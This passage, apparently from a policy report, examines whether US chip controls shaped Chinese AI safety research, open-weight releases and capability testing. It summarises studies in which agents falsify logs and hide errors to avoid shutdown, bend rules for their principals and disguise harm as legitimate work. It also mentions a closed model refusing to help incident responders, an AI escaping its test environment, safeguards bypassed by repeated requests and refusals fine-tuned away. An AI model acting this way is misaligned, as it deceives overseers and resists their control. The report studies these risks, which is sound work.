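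Paper counts also don't measure quality. Concordia tried to account for this in the 2024 report by checking the senior authors' records. In 8 of the 11 groups, at least one senior author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked among the most cited 2 percent in their field. Concordia calls these measures "incomplete and lagging".

### What the papers are about

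Alignment was the most common subject in the 2024 report. Work on robustness, meaning resistance to attacks and unusual inputs, was also strong. For example, Tsinghua researchers and the company RealAI attacked Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V with doctored images. Researchers working on evaluation had begun to move from testing for offensive language and bias to testing for more dangerous behaviour. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, published a test with more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, malware and critical infrastructure. A Tianjin University group tested models for signs of power-seeking.

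Concordia AI's newsletters give a rougher picture of later years, since their editors pick papers that seem interesting and don't count papers by topic. *AI Safety in China #17*, from autumn 2024, features work on "weak-to-strong deception", in which a capable model misleads the weaker one that supervises it. *AI Safety in China #19*, from early 2025, features several papers on superalignment, the problem of overseeing systems more capable than their overseers. *AI Safety in China #23*, from late 2025, includes attempts to measure the risk that agents copy themselves and to make protein-design models safe. *AI Safety in China #24* notes a turn towards more realistic tests.

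The research focus then shifted to AI agents. An autonomous agent called OpenClaw became popular in early 2026 and alarmed the Chinese cybersecurity authorities. Tsinghua and the payments company Ant Group responded with a security framework covering five layers of such a system, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute built a tool to audit it. By spring, Concordia AI described a "flood" of papers on agent security.

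Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, made up a much smaller part of the 2024 count than other subjects. Concordia AI attributes this partly to its own counting rule, which excludes much interpretability research because the models used are too small. The export controls would produce the same pattern if a chip shortage kept Chinese researchers from running large models. But researchers with plenty of chips also often choose small models for this work because they are easier to understand.

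Researchers usually study oversight of stronger models by having a small model supervise a somewhat larger one, which doesn't need much compute. The appearance of this research in 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the supply of chips. None of the five papers that Concordia AI summarises at length in its spring 2026 newsletter includes experiments that need a great deal of compute, such as training a large model from scratch on filtered text. But such experiments are rare in university research everywhere, and five hand-picked papers are too few to show that China lags.

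### Three papers from 2026

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned phone company China Mobile, is about agents that are too eager to finish a job. The researchers gave agents built on ten frontier models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. According to Concordia AI's summary, eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Some agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Others bent the rules to benefit the person or organisation they served. Models with stronger reasoning misbehaved just as much, but they deceived less and broke rules more openly, with a justification. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, because these tasks had no honest solution.

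Shanghai AI Lab's *AgentDoG*, a monitoring model, offers a partial remedy. It reads the record of an agent's actions, flags unsafe ones, and identifies where the danger came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The laboratory reports that AgentDoG diagnoses failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two much larger American models. That comparison probably favours AgentDoG, because its developers could train it on their own categories of failure. They released versions with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, all of which can run on a single chip, and a test set of 500 agent records that people had checked.

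The comparison also shows that Chinese researchers can make some use of American models despite the blocks on both sides, as the Tsinghua team did with GPT-4V. They can send a model questions and score its answers, which is enough for a benchmark.

A team around the computer scientist Yang Min at Fudan University in Shanghai wanted to make agent tests easier to build. Engineers normally write each test environment by hand, which is slow, or have a language model simulate it, which leads to contradictions such as a deleted file reappearing. The team's *AutoControl Arena* runs the files, databases and tools as real code and uses a language model only for dialogue and other flexible parts. In its tests, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing as legitimate work. The method mostly saves engineers' time, which may be worth more to a Chinese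 laboratory than chips if its engineers are busy moving software to Huawei hardware.

A university group could plausibly afford all three projects. Companies also co-wrote several papers that the newsletter lists without describing, including a Tsinghua and Tencent study of safety risks that arise during training and a set of science safety tests by Shanghai AI Lab and ByteDance.

### Work that companies keep to themselves

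A count of papers misses work that companies do not publish, and Chinese companies publish little about the safety of their own products. SemiAnalysis checked 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had such a result by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

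Some of those companies do test in private. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that DeepSeek reportedly runs internal evaluations for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Lee thinks Chinese developers worry most about breaking content rules, which can immediately endanger their business. That would explain why results go unpublished, even without a chip shortage. A company needs almost no compute to publish a test it has already run.

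Lack of money may limit researchers outside companies more than lack of chips does. Of the 28 key groups in 2026, 20 are at universities. In an October essay summarised by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argues that China offers independent safety researchers few full-time jobs and "basically no money". Foreign charities can't easily fund this work, because Chinese law requires them to register an office or work through a Chinese partner whose bank account handles the funds. EconoTimes points out that the available figures do not show how much independent groups receive, so Corvino's claim is hard to check. If he is right, many of the missing papers would not have been written even with unlimited H200s.

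### Why growth proves little

Concordia AI counts only Chinese papers, so China's share of world output could have fallen while its total rose. If China had published 6 of the world's 60 safety papers in a month of 2023 and 57 of 800 in April 2026, its share would have dropped from 10 percent to 7. The Chinese figures in this example are real, but the world totals are invented. Chinese output grew by about 130 percent a year from mid-2023 to April 2026, so China's share fell over that period only if output in the rest of the world grew faster. Since June 2025 Chinese output has grown by roughly 75 percent a year, so the rest of the world had to exceed only that rate for China's share to fall.

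China's share of the world's AI safety research could have risen or fallen since the controls began. Interest in AI safety has also surged in the United States and Europe, and AI tools now help researchers everywhere to write code and draft papers. A falling share would not show that the chip controls had held back Chinese research, since more generous Western funding could also cause it.

The total is also a poor way to detect the kind of harm that a chip shortage would do. Suppose that China would have published 60 papers in April 2026 without the controls, six of them based on compute-intensive experiments, and that the controls prevented half of those six. The total would fall to 57, which is well within the chance variation of a single month, even though China would have lost half of its most compute-intensive safety research.

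A chip shortage could even increase the total number of papers, because a group that can't get enough chips for one large training experiment may instead write three benchmark papers that need little compute. The shortage has been partial, though. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on recent Nvidia chips that they access through partners abroad. If tighter enforcement closed that route, the growth of the past three years would be a poor guide to future output.

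### A study that could find an effect

A chip shortage should hurt compute-heavy safety research much more than compute-light research, so a better test would compare the two. Researchers would collect safety papers from China and elsewhere, starting well before October 2022, and sort their topics into these two groups. They would then check whether the heavy topics fell behind the light ones by more in China than in other countries. This comparison, which economists call a triple difference, cancels out anything that lifts all Chinese safety research equally, such as a new government priority, and anything that makes heavy topics less fashionable worldwide.

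With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | Heavy papers, before | Heavy papers, after | Light papers, before | Light papers, after | Heavy per 100 light, before | Heavy per 100 light, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 20 | 60 | 80 | 480 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Elsewhere | 100 | 500 | 300 | 1,800 | 33.3 | 27.8 |

Outside China, the ratio of heavy to light papers fell by a sixth. If China's ratio had fallen by the same proportion, it would have published 100 heavy papers alongside its 480 light ones. It published 60, which is 40 fewer, although its total grew from 100 papers to 540.

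Even this large loss would be hard to prove. If papers appear at random, the 95 percent confidence interval in the example runs from a loss of two-thirds of China's heavy papers to a gain of a tenth. The interval is wide mainly because the example has only 20 heavy papers from before the controls. The true number may be even smaller, since few people anywhere worked on the safety of large models in 2022. Researchers could learn more from each paper by recording the size of the largest model its authors trained, or the chip-hours they used. They could then detect a shift towards smaller models even if the number of papers stayed the same.

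It would be safer to sort papers into compute-heavy and compute-light groups by topic, based on how much compute similar work used outside China, than by the compute each paper used. If a Chinese team had shrunk its experiment for lack of chips, sorting by the compute used would put its paper in the light group, and a loss of heavy research would look partly like growth in light research. The sample would also have to include papers on small models, which Concordia's database leaves out.

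Choosing the dates to compare is also difficult. Researchers could repeat the comparison for the rules of October 2022 and October 2023 and for the halt to H20 sales in April 2025, allowing perhaps six months to a year for experiments to become papers. If the controls reduced safety publishing, the effect should fade when chip supply improves. The permission to sell H200s is a poor test of this because Beijing kept most of the chips out. The dates when chips reached particular laboratories would be more useful than the dates when BIS changed its rules.

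The method still could not separate the effect of the controls from that of anything else that hit compute-heavy research only in China, such as Beijing's import limits or a shortage of capital. A comparison with Microsoft Research Asia might help, because its Beijing staff work among Chinese colleagues but can presumably use Microsoft's data centres abroad. If its work on compute-heavy topics kept up while that of nearby universities fell behind, a lack of compute would be a likelier explanation than Chinese politics or academic fashion, though Microsoft's money would also make a difference. However, one laboratory produces too few papers to settle the question.

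Nobody appears to have published such a study. The closest is an event study of software activity, which does not measure safety research. The database could supply Chinese papers on large models from April 2023 onwards, but someone would have to collect earlier papers, papers on small models and foreign papers by the same rules.

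## Have the controls pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency and open release?

Chip controls gave Chinese developers a good reason to use less compute and probably sped up research on how to do so. Their effect on open release is harder to determine, because Chinese companies had commercial and political reasons to publish their models' weights anyway. Open release affects safety because it lets any researcher examine the model and any user remove its safeguards.

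### Four policy events on GitHub

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a response to US policy on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers who want to build on someone else's project usually start by "forking" it, which puts a copy in their own account. The researchers counted each project's weekly forks over a five-week window around four events, using the week before each event as the baseline. The events were the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which mainly subsidises American chipmaking, and the export rules of 7 October 2022, 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024.

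Across the four events, weekly forks of projects related to large language models rose by an average of 143 per thousand projects among users the study associates with China, and by 12 per thousand among those it associates with the United States. The gap was widest around the export rules that directly limited access to chips.

The weakest part of the study is its method for assigning forks to countries. It counts a fork as Chinese if the hour on the timestamp is 17 or earlier, and as American if it is later. GitHub records time in UTC, so if the researchers used the timestamps unchanged, the "China" group covers 18 hours of the day, from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing. Those hours also include the whole working day in India, nearly all of it in Europe, and the morning in New York. A rise in forks spread evenly around the clock would increase the China figure three times as much as the US figure.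 The reported ratio is about 12 to 1, so an even spread can't explain all of it, but some of the forks counted as Chinese were surely made in India and Europe.

The baseline is also a problem for the October 2022 rule, because the week before the rule was China's National Day holiday. Forks by Chinese programmers would probably have risen the next week without any new rule. Jin and colleagues partly correct for this by also subtracting the China-US gap for projects unrelated to language models, which should remove the effect of a general return to work. But the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include that correction.

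DeepSeek-V3 is a bigger concern for this result than ChatGPT. This popular Chinese open-weight model came out on 26 December 2024, within the five-week window for that month's rule, so programmers may have been responding to the model rather than the rule. OpenAI released ChatGPT 54 days after the October 2022 rule, when that rule's window had already closed.

Even with perfect location data, the study would show only that Chinese programmers copied more open software after US announcements. They might have wanted to secure tools they feared losing. Copying software is different from a company publishing its own model, and Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers also adopted American open models extensively. They report an association and do not claim that the announcements caused the copying. They also did not measure safety research, so a copied project in their data could be a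 safety tool or something unrelated to safety.

### Doing more with fewer chips

Jin and colleagues searched AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for six ways of saving resources: compressing models, fine-tuning only a small part of a model, running models faster, training them with less compute, using less memory, and running them on phones and other small devices. As the study's second main result, they report that China's emphasis on these subjects rose relative to that of the United States after the October 2022 rule, and they name compression, partial fine-tuning, running models faster and running them on small devices in particular.

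A chip shortage could well have this effect. DeepSeek trained V3 and its successor R1 on the H800, a chip whose links to other chips Nvidia deliberately slowed, so DeepSeek's engineers had an unusually strong incentive to reduce traffic between chips. Engineers who adapt models to Huawei's hardware have similar reasons to seek efficiency.

However, the study compares numbers of papers, not shares, so "emphasis" is the wrong word for what it measures. Suppose efficiency always makes up 10 percent of AI research in both countries. If China goes from 1,000 AI papers a quarter to 3,000 and the United States from 1,000 to 2,000, China's efficiency papers rise from 100 to 300 and America's from 100 to 200. By the study's measure, China has gained 100 papers on the United States, although neither country has changed its emphasis. These figures are invented, but Jin and colleagues do report that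 China's AI output grew sharply relative to America's. They also count each author separately, so a paper with eight Chinese authors counts eight times. If Chinese teams grew faster than American ones, that would widen the gap further.

The release of ChatGPT is a serious alternative explanation for Chinese developers' push towards efficiency. The baseline is the third quarter of 2022, just before the chip controls and ChatGPT, which Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues call "dual shocks" to Chinese developers in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Once millions of people were using chatbots, developers everywhere wanted to run them more cheaply. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who faced no chip controls, created vLLM, a widely used program that lets the same chips generate two to four times as much text. According to Stanford's AI Index, which Jin and colleagues cite, the cost of running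 a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The controls probably strengthened an incentive that Chinese developers would have had anyway.

A fairer test would use each country's share of papers on efficiency, and would check whether Chinese laboratories with few chips changed subject more than those with large stocks. Following individual researchers from one subject to the other would show directly whether efficiency work drew people away from safety. Growth in efficiency papers doesn't show this, since Chinese safety papers multiplied in the same years. Some efficiency methods also reduce the computing power that safety research needs. A university group that adjusts only a small fraction of a model's parameters can run alignment experiments on a server that couldn't retrain the whole model.

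### Why give a model away?

A chip shortage could push companies towards open release. A company that lacks the chips to serve all its users can publish the model's weights and let other people run it on their own chips. The company gains users, and outside developers improve the model for free.

Chip controls are neither necessary nor sufficient for open release. Meta published the weights of its Llama models although the controls didn't limit how many Nvidia chips it could buy. Baidu was subject to the controls but kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, and Alibaba has become more closed with some of its models while still short of compute.

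Chinese developers' late entry into the market may explain more of their move to open release than the controls do. Meinhardt and colleagues describe Chinese laboratories rushing to build language models after ChatGPT, and soon centring that effort on open-weight models. A newcomer with a slightly worse model will struggle to charge for it, but programmers will try it if it is free. According to Jin and colleagues, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Moonshot both started with a mixture of open and closed models and became more open later.

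Chinese companies give commercial reasons for their decisions about whether to release weights. Graylin and colleagues report that heads of Chinese laboratories at the World AI Conference in July 2026 said the government was not pressing them to close their weights, and described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision. Companies earn little from text chatbots in China, so they look abroad for growth, where free weights help to advertise an unfamiliar brand. Executives who want foreign customers have reason to play down the state's role, so their statements aren't conclusive. But their account explains why companies under the same government and the same chip controls made different choices.

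The Chinese government favoured openness well before the chip controls. Its "Internet Plus" strategy encouraged open, collaborative innovation in 2015, and its five-year plan adopted in 2021 supported open-source communities. Kristy Loke, a contributor to Graylin and colleagues' report, traces part of this policy to American sanctions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei from 2018, which persuaded Beijing that it could not rely on buying core technology. Huawei later developed an open operating system after losing access to parts of Google's Android. If Loke is right, American pressure made China more open, but much of the effect came before the chip controls began in October 2022, and lifting them would not necessarily reverse it.

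### What researchers gain from open weights

Safety researchers who have a model's weights can study its internals, retrain it to see which safeguards survive, and repeat a test years later on exactly the same system. Repeating a test may not be possible with a closed model, because the company can change or withdraw it at any time.

Researchers have taken up Chinese models quickly. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for studies that used language models as a research tool or an object of study. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used several model families, 62.1 percent included Alibaba's Qwen and 64.6 percent included OpenAI's GPT models. Such papers often compare or evaluate models, but Dunivin did not count safety research separately.

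The benefit is less evenly spread among papers that use only one model family. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin found that 37.1 percent of such papers with Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, against 9.2 percent of those with no visible link to China. Jin and colleagues found similar levels of interest in the two countries, but they counted models named in titles and abstracts. Dunivin checked the full text for actual use, so those figures are the better guide to what researchers rely on. They suggest that open release has helped researchers in China most, which makes sense because American companies block their services there.

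Open weights also let outsiders test a model without the developer's cooperation. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has assessed 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, according to Concordia AI.

Open release can also help defenders. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, defenders used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 in their response because a closed American model had refused to help. Graylin and colleagues mention the case as a sign of how entangled the two countries' AI industries are. It also shows a drawback of strict safeguards on closed models, since a request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out.

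### What users can remove

A user who has the weights can fine-tune a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and can run it where the developer can't monitor it. Some models may not need fine-tuning. The newsletter AI Under Heaven reported in July 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute could get past DeepSeek's safeguards on cybersecurity just by repeating the request. A company that finds such a flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user at once. DeepSeek can fix its own service, but it can't recall or repair copies already downloaded.

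Testing before release can also miss abilities that a model gains when others modify it. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official open-weight releases from China and the United States with 1,792 versions that other developers had made from such models. In every size class, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones on tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, with the largest advantage among small models. The tests did not cover dangerous skills, and the data end in March 2025. However, someone could improve a model's hacking ability in the same way after its developer had finished testing.

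The size of the best models offers a little protection against misuse. Z.ai's newest model, GLM-5.3, needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), so it won't run on an ordinary laptop. But it fits on three 80-gigabyte chips, which would cost $7.50 an hour to rent at $2.50 per chip-hour. That cost may deter casual misuse, but not organized criminals.

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by several months at hacking, which gives defenders time to use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their software. If chip controls help to keep Chinese models behind, they make each open release less dangerous. But chip scarcity may also lead companies to release more models openly, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

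### A two-week delay

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 suggests that at least one Chinese developer now takes this risk seriously. The company presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because, as Cornelißen reports, the model had become better at finding security flaws than Z.ai had planned. On ExploitBench, one of the attack-skill tests in Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, against 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August after two extra weeks of safety evaluation, according to the Chinese technology news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (IT之家, 2026).

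Z.ai wanted to use the delay to strengthen the model's safeguards. Stronger refusals will stop casual misuse, but users can train them away. The delay would do more lasting good if Z.ai used the model to find flaws in common software and gave its maintainers time to fix them.

The new licence doesn't add much protection either. It requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service. Those are big cloud companies, which are easy to identify and among the least likely to help a criminal. Still, Z.ai gave up two weeks in a fast-moving market, apparently because of a dangerous capability rather than a content rule. That is some evidence against the view that Chinese laboratories treat safety purely as compliance.

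### China's own export controls

From June 2026, Chinese officials held private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

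The government's proposal of 16 October was much milder than that. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports, and took comments until 15 November. Until they adopt a final list, the Ministry of Commerce requires exporters to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or pass control of it to a foreign owner (商务部, 2026).

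According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine South Wind Window, the technology behind a large model becomes restricted if the model meets any of three tests: at least 10²⁶ operations of compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. At realistic efficiency, 10,000 H200s would take more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations, so few Chinese models are likely to meet the compute test. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 meet the parameter test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but it meets the capability test.

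Most of these models escape the restrictions because their weights are already public. For a model that meets one of the tests, the rules depend mostly on how a company offers it abroad:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a paid connection | Not covered |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Not covered |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence for the developer |
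| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence can apply |
| As a closed model installed on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence required |

Automatic licences should come almost as soon as a company files, according to a ministry spokesperson quoted in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026). The draft would separately ban exports of models trained on "core" data, whatever their size, and restrict exports of those trained on "important" data, both of which are categories of government-protected data.

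The draft helps explain why lab heads denied in July that they were under any pressure to close their weights, while the press was reporting talks about restrictions. Graylin suggested at the time that the labs might not know of the plans, that officials might disagree, or that the restrictions might be narrower than a general move to closed models. The October text best fits the last explanation. Wagner and Lindblad (2026), in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, called the new controls "not the end of open weight". Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had state approval for global use of their models, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), which cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

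The government gives safety as one of its reasons for the proposed export restrictions. In Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry cites the risk that attackers could use AI to write malicious code, and the draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating such code. But the ministry also wants to keep valuable technology under Chinese control. 荣 stresses the case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion, but Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. Back in July, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* wrote that it was unclear whether the talk of restrictions reflected concern about alignment or about leaking know-how.

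The treatment of weights suggests that the aim is to protect know-how. A company needs an ordinary licence to install a closed model for a single foreign bank, but gets an automatic one to offer an equally capable model to everyone in the world. This makes little sense as protection against misuse, since criminals can use the open model too. It makes more sense if the aim is to stop foreign companies from buying exclusive control of Chinese technology while letting Chinese models keep spreading. The American AI Diffusion Rule would similarly have controlled closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted open ones.

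The draft could still affect safety research because it would also restrict exports of AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities, which evaluators need to test how well a model can hack. Published methods are exempt, and joint research that uses foreign resources qualifies for automatic licences, so the immediate burden on researchers should be small. But companies would have to file before each new open release of a listed model, and officials could stop a release by no longer making the licence automatic, whether they thought the model was dangerous or just valuable.

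## Who tests Chinese models for dangerous capabilities, and are they short of compute?

Several Chinese institutions test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the most capable institution also trains large models, so it has chips. None of them appears to have the authority to demand an unreleased model and check whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Chinese regulators review chatbots before launch, but mainly for content. A chip shortage could limit the most demanding tests, but the known gaps in Chinese testing mostly have other causes.

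### A safety institute without a laboratory

Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing frontier models in November 2023. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It is a network of existing institutions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two bodies under the industry ministry, one of them the research institute CAICT.

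*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names four people who helped build the institute: Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science; Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet; and Zeng Yi, who works on AI ethics and safety at the Academy of Sciences. Their worries about catastrophic risk seem sincere. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves, which would eliminate them if they did nothing.

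The British institute began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Four months after CnAISDA's launch, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its address and phone number were Tsinghua's, and its website was only in English. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an official of China's economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs the association. But its exact place in the bureaucracy is unclear.

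CnAISDA mostly organises discussions and doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do. Its launch document called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, but didn't set any. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it hosted panels where Chinese and foreign experts discussed the risks of AI agents and ways to verify agreements, and companies renewed their safety commitments under its name. It also gave China an institute to represent it at international meetings, after the country had missed the founding of the network of national institutes.

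Singer and colleagues do not cite chip controls in their account of CnAISDA's origins, which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents. They trace the idea to a few Chinese scientists who were already worried about AI safety in the late 2010s, and then to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which a Chinese delegation attended and where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute, and CnAISDA was set up as a network so the government did not have to choose between them.

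American pressure might still have made Chinese officials keener on international recognition, but that isn't needed to explain CnAISDA. Canada, France and India, which faced no comparable controls, built their own institutes as networks around the same time. The one American restriction that clearly affected CnAISDA came in March 2025, a month after its launch, when the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List. The listing may deter foreign partners, but it came too late to explain why the association started without a budget.

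### The institutions that run the tests

Shanghai AI Lab has the strongest technical record. It trains its own models, including the InternLM series, and runs OpenCompass, a system that tests open and closed models on hundreds of benchmarks and lets other researchers repeat the comparisons. In July 2025 the lab published a framework for managing frontier risks that it wrote with Concordia AI, and the two then used it to assess about 20 Chinese and foreign models.

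The assessment covered seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. The framework uses a yellow line as an early warning of these dangers and a red line to mark intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line can go into routine use with monitoring. If a model crosses the yellow line, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and limit who can use it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should stop developing or deploying it.

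No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or deception. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed it. A model can score highly on questions about pathogens without being able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Testing whether it can do so requires experiments with people, who are a larger expense than chips.

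AI Frontiers notes that the study's methods resembled those of American and British testers. The team used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Chip controls do not stop Chinese researchers from using such public tools. A February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, adds methods for reducing the risks.

Shanghai AI Lab also has a conflict of interest. Triolo, writing in the report by Graylin and colleagues, notes that the lab is a model developer, a state-supported institute, a commercial operation and a potential judge of its competitors. He finds little public evidence that it can demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek or Tencent, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model.

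The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi directs, started in September 2024 and works for the city of Beijing. It was not one of CnAISDA's eight members at launch, but Zeng is one of the association's experts. Its ForesightSafety Bench covers autonomous agents, robots, the use of AI in science, and catastrophic and existential risks. Triolo sees a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the testing infrastructure and Beijing works out which risks to test for.

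CAICT runs the most regular testing programme, but participation is voluntary. For the 2026 round, companies could register their models for tests in June and July and receive certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). In its July 2025 assessment of 15 open coding models, CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". It anonymises most of the results it publishes, so a bad rating puts little public pressure on the model's developer.

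In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark. Concordia AI calls this the benchmark's most comprehensive overhaul so far, but notes that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. CAICT still does a lot of content testing. It and Ant Group reported that 6 percent of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive subjects, which they called a new type of "content security risk".

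### Standards that warn more than they require

TC260, the committee that wrote China's chatbot standard, also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to the risks it thinks China should prepare for. In the first version, from September 2024, TC260 said future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes new principles for grading how serious a risk is.

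Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that it warns AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", so an official Chinese document now raises the concern that AI systems could speed up their own development.

The 2025 framework says that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but it mainly asks for better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) calls this response unsatisfying. People who helped write the 2025 version of the framework told Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, that frontier safety was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it.

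TC260 gave the subject its own working group in March 2026, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the police ministry's research institute and two cybersecurity bodies. At the first meeting, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they appear, and for countries to recognise each other's test results. The committee's priorities for 2026 include agents, safeguards and the protection of personal data, but none specifically mentions tests for biological, chemical or hacking capability.

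Zhou is part of CnAISDA's circle and can use this role to turn its concerns into standards. Zhou also heads a laboratory that trains models, so the role lets Zhou shape tests that the laboratory's competitors may have to pass. So far, though, Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments but don't require them.

### What Concordia AI has measured

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that counts Chinese safety papers, also tests models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It tests each model's capability and safety on benchmarks and combines the scores into a Risk Index, so a very capable model with strong safeguards can score lower than a less capable one with weaker safeguards.

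The first report, from late 2025, covered 15 developers. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* says that the highest risk index recorded so far had risen over the year by 31 percent for hacking, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. These records can only rise, and they reflect the riskiest model rather than the typical one. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax became riskier at first, then improved in some areas.

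In the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In July it launched a second version of its platform and reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from changes to the tests, unless Concordia also rescored older models with the new version.

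The most detailed outside evaluation of a Chinese model so far is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026. DeepSeek paid for it, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no power to change the findings. Concordia compared the model with its predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without guardrails.

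V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and could help with practical laboratory problems. In all five areas Concordia tested, its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open models.

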